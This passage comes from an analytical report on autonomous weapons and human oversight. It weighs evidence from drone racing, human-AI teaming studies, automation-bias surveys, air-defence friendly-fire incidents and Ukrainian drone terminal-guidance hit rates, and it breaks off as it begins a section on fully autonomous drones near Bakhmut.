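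Federal News Network also notes that the aircraft fought at visual range, a couple of miles apart. It isn't entirely clear what the opponent was. The magazine describes a crewed F-16, while the 310th Space Wing's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* describes software responding to "a simulated threat", which could mean an F-16 playing the enemy or an enemy that existed only in a computer.

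The X-62A carried two people, so it couldn't make turns that no human body can withstand. Any advantage its software had must therefore have come from better flying.

### Drone racing

Researchers have published much more about drone races, in which pilots steer small quadcopters through a series of gates while watching video from the drone's camera. Ukrainian and Russian pilots fly first-person-view attack drones in much the same way. In 2019 the two best autonomous entries in a major competition took almost twice as long as a professional pilot to finish the course, according to *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023).

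By June 2022 software was beating champion drone pilots, but only with tracking equipment that the pilots didn't have. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes races in Zurich against three champions, in which fixed motion-capture cameras around the arena gave the software its drone's almost exact position. Kaufmann and colleagues consider such comparisons unfair, because a human pilot sees only what the drone's camera sees.

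Their own program, Swift, raced the same three champions using only its drone's onboard sensors and computer. The drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, and the pilots had a week to practise on the track. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races, including at least half of those against each pilot, and its best time was 17.47 seconds, compared with 17.96 for the fastest human.

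Swift lost ten races. It hit the other drone in four, hit a gate in four, and was slower than the human pilot in two. The pilots usually won because they crashed less or could keep flying after a crash, which Swift had not been trained to do. Swift also did not adjust to its opponent. It flew as fast as it could even with a clear lead, when a human pilot would slow down to be safe.

Kaufmann and colleagues put the delay between sensing and acting at 40 milliseconds for Swift and 220 for expert pilots. A drone flying at 100 km/h travels 5 metres in the extra 180 milliseconds. The comparison is one of the few direct measurements of how much a human slows a machine down, though it applies to steering and not to approving a target. Swift could also sense its own acceleration, which a remote pilot can't feel, while the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

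Swift's developers had also used motion capture on the same track to tune the program beforehand, and Swift could fail if the lighting changed. At a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the organisers banned all motion capture and supplied the drones, each with a single camera. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report in *MonoRace* that their program, from Delft University of Technology, won both the time trial and a knockout tournament against human pilots. Its best time for two laps of 11 gates was 16.56 seconds.

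The claim that autonomous drones beat champions was true of only one of the three autonomous teams in the tournament, Delft's. The other two lost to humans without recording a time. Delft's drone met a human in three heats, and the published results give no finishing time for the human in any of them, or for either drone in the final. In the heats that humans did finish, their times ranged from 19.14 to 24.07 seconds, so Delft's drone was clearly faster when it completed the course.

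The faster versions of Delft's program were less reliable. The most reliable version took about 23 seconds and succeeded on 88% of 43 flights. A user would have to decide how much speed to give up for a drone that arrives more often, which a racing score doesn't settle. Results also depend on the conditions. In *On Your Own* (2025), another comparison in an arena without motion capture, the human was still faster, at 5.04 seconds against 5.60.

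These races test one part of the engagement sequence, guidance to a known target. The gates don't move, and the software has a map of them and knows their size and shape. The results are good evidence that software can handle terminal guidance, but they provide very little evidence about whether it can find a hidden vehicle or tell an ambulance from an army truck.

### When people and software decide together

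A human approver and the software produce a joint result, which may or may not be better than what either would have achieved alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments covered many fields, with participants including doctors, students and online workers.

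They used Hedges' g to compare different kinds of score. It is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the usual spread of scores. A positive g means the combination did better. The last five rows of the table compare the combination with whichever did better alone, the human or the software.

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combination against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
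| Against the better of the two, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Cases where the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Cases where the software was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

A g of −0.23 is a small loss. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would score at about the 41st percentile of the better party's scores. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference in results between creative tasks and decisions probably isn't.

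This is probably the best experimental support for the makers' claim. Approving a target is a choice between set options, and in more than 95% of the combinations a person made the final decision after seeing the software's output, much as an operator approving a target does. If a weapon's software is better than its operator at telling targets from other objects, these results suggest that giving the operator the final say will make decisions worse on average.

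In one set of experiments described by Vaccaro and colleagues, adding a person lowered accuracy on a task where people were worse than the software and raised it on a task where they were better. Both tasks used the same pool of participants, the same display and software that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the software, which was worse than the software alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the software, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the software at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it.

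The experimenters could pick the better of the operator and the software after seeing the scores, but a commander in a war would need to know in advance which is better, and the answer could change with the place.

Plain accuracy treats a missed target and a wrong engagement as equal mistakes, so the scores may also hide what matters most. Vaccaro and colleagues found that results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular weapon.

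A follow-up on generative AI (programs that produce text, images and other content) found the same pattern in mostly different studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report that combinations outperformed humans alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the result doesn't show that the loss has grown. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

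The follow-up also found that combinations did better when people and software handled different parts of the task. The earlier review had only three experiments of this kind, too few to tell whether dividing the task helped. The finding favours arrangements such as terminal guidance, which divide the work this way. However, none of these experiments tested a weapon, and the researchers warn that the link between dividing the task and better performance may not be causal.

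### Checking a machine's advice

An approver can err by accepting bad advice (automation bias) or by rejecting good advice (algorithm aversion). Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw an aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to say whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then got a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. Some heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, others that it was still in training.

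People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. If they are right, operators who take a short course on AI could trust a weapon more than those who take none.

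Applying this to weapons has two problems. First, the participants were bad at the task. In practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback, they averaged 2.65 right out of 5, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Second, the experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, even when they described the adviser as extensively tested. Real software that had passed such tests should be right far more than half the time, so some of the trust that was a mistake in this survey would be sensible in real use.

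For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% right during practice against the public's 52%. In the easier rounds, where the picture held enough information to check the algorithm's advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%.

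This result favors keeping a human approver, since it suggests that trained people catch most of the bad advice they can check. The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, as a careful operator should. But the experiment can't show that training caused the gap between the cadets and the public. West Point selects its students, more of the cadets were men, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar. The gap did remain after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex and background in AI.

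Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 44–45% of trials, which would be a serious problem if approvers did the same with real targets. That figure is doubtful. The researchers say they kept only trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted that answer about half the time. The 236 cadets did five easy rounds each and got an algorithm's advice in four out of nine, which makes about 524 trials, or about 262 with a contradiction. The published total is 516. The count seems to include trials in which the participant was already right and the algorithm agreed. If so, the true rate of rejecting good advice could be quite different.

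The order of events also favoured the humans, because participants gave their own answer before they heard the advice, whereas a weapon's approver usually sees the software's suggestion first. Someone who has already committed to an answer is probably less likely to defer to a machine. A designer could copy this by hiding the software's identification until the operator has identified the target, but this would take longer, and the operator would have to see enough of the target to judge it.

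Better software may make the approver's job harder. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An approver whose software has been right 500 times in a row has little reason to check the next recommendation closely. In both aircraft surveys, the adviser was wrong half the time, which may have made participants more alert than they would be in practice.

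Neither survey tested supervisors, who typically fail by doing nothing when the machine has missed something or is about to make a mistake. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure such errors, because participants always got a prompt. The cadets finished in a median of 12 minutes, well under the half-hour that Bainbridge cites as the limit for keeping watch. The simulated drone missions that Cummings and Mitchell ran came closer to a supervisor's job. The X-62A's safety pilots never had to take back control, so their flights didn't show how fast a person who has only been watching can do so.

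### What the experiments leave out

No one in these experiments tried to deceive the people or the software. The aircraft in the surveys had three identifying features, and the experimenters sometimes hid one but never faked one. The racing gates didn't move. A real enemy would use decoys and camouflage and would look for whatever fools the software most reliably. A change of lighting might have fooled Swift. Decoys fool people too, and these results don't show whether they would fool people or software more often.

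The surveys also included no civilian aircraft, and participants couldn't answer "neither". The surveys therefore tested whether people confuse friendly and enemy aircraft, but not whether they mistake an airliner for a bomber. Skill at telling two kinds of warplane apart may not help an approver recognize a farmer's truck as civilian, and software trained only on military vehicles may also fail to recognize it.

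Fear probably affects some operators more than others. Banger could crash without being hurt, and a pilot in a real fight might do worse than he did, or fly more carefully. A remote pilot or an approver far from the front isn't in the same danger as a crew under fire, so a test on a calm person at a screen is more realistic for them.

The cadets had little at stake, since they earned bonus points worth only 0.1% of their course and their mistakes killed nobody. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became warier of algorithms as the stakes rose, so real approvers might reject more suggestions, good and bad, than the cadets did.

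Kahn and colleagues note that an army's standard procedures might require its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who followed those procedures would approve bad targets even without any bias. An experiment that tests people one at a time, with no commander waiting for an answer, wouldn't detect this problem. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing whole teams instead.

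## Case records: air defence crews and aircraft pilots

Warships and missile batteries have carried highly automated defences since the 1980s, and official investigators have examined several serious failures. The crews in these cases faced danger and confusion that laboratory tests leave out. However, investigators do not open inquiries when a crew rightly holds its fire or a machine rightly shoots down a missile, so the records show how people and software fail but not how often.

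### How crews supervise automatic defences

Besides Aegis, these cases involve two other American systems: Patriot, the Army's ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, and Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that is a ship's last defence against missiles. Under defined conditions, all three can select and engage targets without a person firing each shot, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026).

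Phalanx has the simplest controls. In automatic mode, the gun fires by itself. In manual mode, it does not fire but should sound an alarm when its radar tracks something, according to an official in the Los Angeles Times article *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. A crew can also leave it in stand-by, but someone must then change the mode before the gun is useful.

The rules that Aegis commanders set in advance are called "doctrines". *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), matches these doctrines to Patriot's modes. A "track" is the system's record of one moving object.

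| What the software does | Aegis | Patriot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shows each track and leaves a person to identify it | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Labels each track as friendly, unknown or hostile | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode |
| Picks out threats, which a person must decide to engage | Auto SM doctrine | Semiautomatic engagement mode |
| Fires at threats that meet set conditions unless a person stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

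The human is in the loop in the third row and on the loop in the fourth. Raytheon, which makes Patriot, has blurred that distinction by describing the system as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

Both systems label a track using its position, speed and any electronic signals it gives off. They also use Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio system that sends a coded challenge to an aircraft and checks for the right reply. An officer who activates the Auto-Special doctrine therefore decides in advance which combination of these clues justifies firing. The ship may fail to fire at a real missile if the conditions are too narrow, or it may fire at an airliner if they are too broad, with only seconds for the crew to notice.

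### The Stark: a defence that nobody switched on

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The ship had a Phalanx, anti-aircraft missiles, a 76 mm gun and launchers for chaff, which confuses a missile's radar. The crew used none of them, according to the U.S. Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp.

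The crew had plenty of warning. At about 8:15 p.m., almost an hour before the attack, the captain learned that an Iraqi aircraft was flying south over the Gulf. He told the tactical action officer, who was running the ship's combat information centre, to watch it closely. By 9:01 the ship was tracking the fighter on its own radar. Two minutes later, when the fighter was 43 nautical miles away, a sailor asked to send it a standard radio warning, and the officer told him to wait. The fighter turned towards the ship at about 9:05, but nobody in the centre noticed until about 9:07, when it launched the first missile. It launched the second a minute later, and both hit the ship at about 9:09.

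Phalanx was in stand-by for the whole attack. The sailor assigned to operate it had gone to the toilet at about 8:50. Nobody was acting as weapons control officer either, and when an ensign went to take over that console, he had to ask the ship's second-in-command to get out of the chair. A lookout saw a missile coming, but his warning never reached the tactical action officer, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* also recounts.

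The captain said he had been keeping the Phalanx gun in manual mode and had no time to switch it to automatic. Sources told the Los Angeles Times that it should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode, and they were troubled that it had not. The Navy found that the gun was in stand-by, which would explain why no alarm sounded.

In automatic mode, the Phalanx might have fired while the officers were still looking for their captain. It might also have missed, since it had a wiring fault and the crew had not test-fired it for eight weeks. Sharp nevertheless concluded that the crew could have protected the ship without taking the first hit if they had used its defences as a whole properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

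The case supports automation because the crew's expectations, rather than slow thinking, kept them from acting. They expected the Iraqi pilot to fly past. They had about four minutes between the fighter's turn and the first hit, much longer than an officer needs to decide to switch on a gun. A weapon that fires without approval would not have helped them unless someone had already put it in automatic mode. Keeping it in that mode all day is risky, since a friendly aircraft that flies towards the ship may also meet the conditions for firing.

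### The Vincennes: correct data, wrong report

After the attack on the Stark, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described this change in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner took off from a nearby airfield that fighters also used. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

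The captain decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the aircraft. He had known of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, but he was occupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and had less than a minute to make the final decision.

The recorded Aegis data showed the airliner climbing, but a petty officer repeatedly announced that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship. By the end he was reportedly yelling. The captain's adviser on air defence could have seen the true altitude on his console, but he passed on the false report without looking. He later said that he "had no reason to doubt" the sailors who made it. Medical officers who examined the case suggested that the petty officer was so sure of an attack that his mind rejected the data that didn't fit. This was close to the opposite of automation bias, because the adviser relied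 on his colleagues instead of the machine.

The equipment also contributed to the error. The F-14 label probably came from an IFF reply in a code that Iranian fighters used but the airliner was not sending. The operator had set the IFF equipment to the range of the airfield, and the setting didn't follow the target automatically, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's large screens also couldn't show altitude as it changed. Crowe recommended redesigning the displays to separate crucial information from the rest.

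Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. Crowe's account supports only the claim that it was climbing. He wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, and that doing so remained "a matter for human judgment".

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and was not answering warnings. Without the F-14 label, he argued, it would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

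If Crowe was right, an automatic rule based on the same clues would have killed the same passengers, possibly sooner. The captain refused his adviser's request to fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals to confirm that the aircraft was a fighter. At the airliner's speed of five to six miles a minute, waiting until it was about nine miles away gained roughly two minutes. The delay didn't help, because the information he received got worse. If Crist was right, a rule that required the target to be descending might have saved the airliner, since the software had the correct altitude. The record shows that people misread accurate data, but whether full automation would have done better depends on the firing conditions written into it.

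### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified one as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot had mistakenly tracked the jet, and the pilot took the battery for an enemy one.

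In the Patriot shootings, the system misidentified aircraft and its operators did not correct the error. The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and said that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. But Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of the incidents the battery was in semiautomatic mode and a person confirmed the attack. So these shootings were not simply failures of weapons acting alone.

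John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, argues that the formal mode matters less than the crew. In a paper that Breaking Defense quotes, he wrote that an automated weapon with poorly trained operators is a "de facto fully automated system". He places it in a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and automation that people can fully rely on. The reviewer in the theoretical example who approved 95% of false flags was in the same position.

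Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Counting the two coalition aircraft it shot down, two of Patriot's eleven engagements (18%) were wrong. Yet coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the chance of a Patriot shooting one down was about one in 20,000 per sortie.

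The Board pointed out that some 60 batteries may have observed those aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. If there were two million observations, two shootings would mean an error rate of one in a million. At that rate, even a trial with 10,000 friendly aircraft flying past would have had only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem.

The Board blamed several problems. The IFF equipment had performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises. The batteries had weak links to the rest of the air defence network, so each could be "very much alone". The Army was also using a protocol suited to heavy missile attacks, even though friendly aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for every enemy missile engaged.

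The Board's remedy was to give operators more involvement and control, along with new software, displays and training. It was in effect accepting slower engagements in exchange for fewer wrong ones, though it also acknowledged that heavy missile attacks would need the automatic design. More control alone would not have been enough in 2003, because an operator with time to doubt the software would still have had unreliable IFF and often nobody to ask.

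### Similar software, different habits

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compared how the Navy used Aegis and the Army used Patriot, since the two systems can do much the same things automatically. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because crews have so little time to deal with a ballistic missile. Critics said training relied more on "rote drills" than on judgment. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War probably made crews trust it even more. According to research quoted in their CSET study, crews learned to engage early and trust the system "without question".

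The Navy preferred human decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and can do so by hand even when Aegis is running automatically. A 1991 training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that didn't reply. But it also said that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A sailor who followed that rule would treat a silent friendly aircraft as an enemy, much as a simple automatic system would.

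Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that the Army's practice built in automation bias, while the Navy's did not prevent a different kind of disaster. Their comparison can't show which practice is safer, because they give no figures for how often each service used its system and the systems had different tasks. A Patriot battery in Iraq mainly had to stop ballistic missiles, whereas an Aegis cruiser has to deal with aircraft, missiles and boats, sometimes all at once.

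*Machine Failing* (2024) puts the blame earlier, on procurement. It argues that a better organizational culture in the Army would not have prevented the Patriot malfunction, because the fault came from a disconnect between the soldiers who used the software and the contractors who wrote it. It also treats software development choices as central to the Vincennes case, though it accepts that human error played a part. The two explanations can both be true, and an investigator who records only "operator error" would miss both. Contractors may write software for a different kind of war from the one being fought, and an army may then train its crews not to question it.

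### The Gettysburg: faulty equipment and a wrong decision

On 22 December 2024, the month after the CSET study came out, the Navy's Aegis cruiser Gettysburg launched two missiles at two of the Navy's own F/A-18 Super Hornets. It was shortly before 2 a.m., and the jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. That jet's two aviators ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet, and nobody died.

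This crew had worse information than the Vincennes crew. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble too. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just taken over without knowing about the IFF fault, so the returning jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. Navy officials later said the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers and they had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

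Even so, the investigators judged that the captain's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent". Other information available to him should have shown that the jets were friendly. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group for only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. A crew is a better safeguard than a single operator only if its members are willing to contradict each other. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", which presumably means that too few people challenged what was happening.

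The record also shows that a late veto can do little. The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Anyone supervising an automatic weapon from another ship would face the same problem.

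Automation would not necessarily have prevented this failure, because Aegis in its automatic mode would have relied on the same faulty IFF and might well have fired too. The crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not shoot at it, and a rule that fired at every contact meeting the same conditions might have done so.

### Pilots and automatic flight

Automation has a better record in aviation. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that it has made air travel much safer, though it may also cause the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted.

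Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also compare the two main makers of airliners. Airbus gives its software more power to keep the aircraft within safe limits, while Boeing has traditionally left the final decision to the pilot. Both companies' airliners carry similar passengers on similar routes, so this comparison is fairer than the one between a cruiser and a missile battery. They found accidents to which each company's design contributed, and they do not rank one philosophy above the other. They think both can work if the maker applies its philosophy consistently and pilots understand what the software will do.

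Fighter aircraft are a clearer example of software outperforming a person. US Air Force F-16s carry an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, the software rolls the wings level, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot. It has rescued pilots who lost consciousness in hard turns and so could not have responded to a warning or a request for approval.

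This reverses the usual arrangement, since the person acts and the machine steps in to prevent a disaster. It is good evidence for letting software take over a narrow task when a pilot cannot respond. But a count of rescues covers only flights on which the pilot had already failed, so it can't show that the software would fly the whole mission better. A fairer test would compare crashes into the ground per flying hour before and after the Air Force installed the system, on similar aircraft and missions. It would also count the times the software interrupted a pilot who was in no danger. The software also doesn't have to choose a target or tell friend from enemy. It only has to avoid the ground, which is almost always the right thing to do.

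Drone landings seem to allow a more direct comparison between pilots and software, though the fleets differ in other ways too. US Air Force pilots long landed the Predator by hand, using the narrow view from a camera. The Army's Gray Eagle, which the same company developed from the Predator, lands itself. The Gray Eagle is also newer and has a different engine, and the two services organised their crews differently. Any of these differences could explain a lower accident rate in either fleet.

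The usual measure, accidents per flying hour, makes the comparison harder still. Suppose two fleets each damage one drone in every 1,000 landings. If flights last 20 hours in the first fleet and five hours in the second, the first will have five landing accidents per 100,000 flying hours and the second will have 20. The second fleet looks four times as dangerous, although its landings are just as safe. To isolate the effect of the software, an investigator would need to count accidents per landing, leave out engine failures and lost links, and compare the same model of drone in similar weather.

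## Battlefield reports: drones in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have used millions of drones against each other since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Remote pilots steer many of them all the way to the target, and software does part of the steering in others. So many flights could provide the comparison between pilots and software that accident records don't, but most published hit rates come from soldiers who fly the drones and companies that sell them. Most evidence about fully autonomous attacks comes from wreckage or from one developer's account.

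### Why a remote pilot can be the weak point

Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone makers. The problems she describes are easiest to follow through a single attack, such as a first-person-view drone chasing a truck.

A jammer drowns out the pilot's link to the drone with radio noise. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot may fly several kilometres without trouble and then lose the drone in the final dive. Larger jammers disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's jammers also interfere with its own drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, commander of the country's drone forces.

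The link can fail even if nobody is jamming it. Hills and buildings block the signal, and the drone has to come down near the ground to hit a truck, so the pilot may lose the picture just before impact. Another drone can relay the signal over the obstacle, but units don't always have one available.

The video may also reach the pilot late. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds. Hitting a moving truck by hand would be very hard with a delay that long, so it probably affects only some flights. The pilot also has less time to correct the aim when approaching the truck head-on than from behind. If the drone flies at 25 metres per second and the truck drives at 15, the drone closes at 10 metres per second from behind and 40 head-on. The last 200 metres therefore take 20 seconds from behind but only 5 head-on.

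Good pilots are scarce. Flying one of these drones takes far more skill than flying a consumer drone that steadies itself, and pilots have to do it while tired and at risk of counter-attack. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and less time to train them. Each pilot can steer only one drone at a time, so extra drones don't help a unit with no free pilots. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* gives similar reasons for both armies' interest in software, and adds that software could speed up decisions.

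Jamming, hills and delay are problems with the link between the drone and its operator. An army can deal with them by improving the link or making the drone less dependent on it, and neither requires software to choose the target. The shortage of pilots is a better argument for full autonomy, because having people approve or supervise every drone would still take their time.

### What terminal guidance takes over

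Ukrainian soldiers call terminal guidance "last-mile navigation". The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds and identifies a target, and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the marked object in the camera image and steers the drone into it, even if the link to the pilot fails. While the link lasts, the pilot can still adjust the aim. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, the pilot can also have the drone hold its course through a jammed area and resume the search on the other side.

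The pilot still decides whether to attack and what to attack, but may lose the chance to call the attack off. CSIS reports that software could once recognize targets from 300 metres away, and now does so from an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. When a pilot marks a truck from 1 km away, the drone is still well outside the range of a portable jammer. But at 25 metres per second, it then takes 40 seconds to arrive, compared with 12 seconds from 300 metres. If a civilian walks up to the truck during that time and the link is down, nobody can stop the attack. The truck also looks smaller from farther away, so it is harder for the pilot to tell whose it is.

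Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, wrote in Salon in September 2026 about a successful use of this arrangement. In November 2025, a Ukrainian pilot selected what was probably a Russian tank, the link to the drone failed, and the drone guided itself the rest of the way and hit the target. She also described a module that guides a drone over its last 500 metres.

The pilot still flies the drone until the last 500 metres, so terminal guidance barely changes how many drones one person can fly at once. But it can ease the shortage of pilots. Soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS. A pilot whose drones hit more often also needs fewer flights to destroy the same number of targets.

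### The published hit rates

Bondar's interviews also suggest that software guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%.

| Claim | Drones | Who made it | Jamming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10–15% of manual missions succeed | Most small, cheap first-person-view drones | Front-line operators, in interviews with CSIS | Not specified |
| Highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time | The same kind | The same operators | Not specified |
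| Guidance software raises success from 10–20% to 70–80% | Drones with autonomous navigation, no model named | Several people in Ukrainian military organisations and companies, in interviews with CSIS | Not specified |
| One or two drones per target are often enough, instead of eight or nine | Drones with autonomous navigation | CSIS, without a count | Not specified |
| Strikes land within about 90 cm, on vehicles moving at up to 64 km/h | Drones with the ZIR guidance kit | CSIS's profile of the maker, without a test record | "Tough", but not measured |

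None of these is an independent count. The agreement on 70–80% among people from several organisations is somewhat reassuring, since each could have seen different drones and missions. But some worked for companies that would benefit from a high number, and they may all have been repeating a figure that was already circulating. The claim about drones per target adds little because it follows from the hit rates. A hit takes about eight attempts at a 12% success rate and between one and two at 75%.

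The size of the improvement depends on the pilot. CSIS says that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a rise from 20% to 70%. A rise from 10% to 80% would be eightfold. For a highly skilled pilot who already hits 30–50% of the time, the software would multiply hits by only 1.4 to 2.7. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from making ordinary pilots as good as the best ones, or better.

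It's also unclear what the percentages are measured against. Suppose pilots launch 100 drones and get 40 close enough to mark a target, and the software then guides 30 of those to a hit. A maker could truthfully report a 75% hit rate, although only 30 of the 100 drones hit anything. If the manual rate counts every launch and the guided rate counts only drones that had a target marked, the comparison greatly exaggerates what the software adds.

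The case for full autonomy also depends on what the figure counts. If 70–80% of all launches with terminal guidance succeed, removing the pilot could add at most 20 to 30 percentage points, and some of the remaining failures must be due to weather, broken parts or enemy fire. If the figure counts only launches in which the pilot marked a target, there is more to gain, because a fully autonomous drone might also complete missions that lose their link before the pilot has found a target.

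The targets may also differ, since VGI-9 helps most against large, valuable ones such as tanks and artillery, while pilots also fly by hand against soldiers in trenches. A "success" may only mean hitting within what operators call a "reasonable" radius, so the drone might strike a tank without destroying it. The figures also leave out attacks on the wrong targets, so they can't be used to tell whether guided drones hit more or fewer civilians.

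In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with such software, about 0.5% of the roughly 2 million drones it built that year. This small share doesn't refute the claims that the software multiplies hits, because the modules were new and armies take time to test and approve equipment. But one Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module for only about $50 to $100, so if units kept buying mostly unguided drones for years, that would be a reason to doubt that the advantage is as large as 70–80% suggests.

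Even if these figures are accurate, they support only terminal guidance with a person choosing the target. The evidence for drones that choose their own targets is limited to a few individual cases.

### The ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones on Russian soldiers two years earlier. He was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. New Scientist published the story on 10 June (Oxford Internet Institute, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026).

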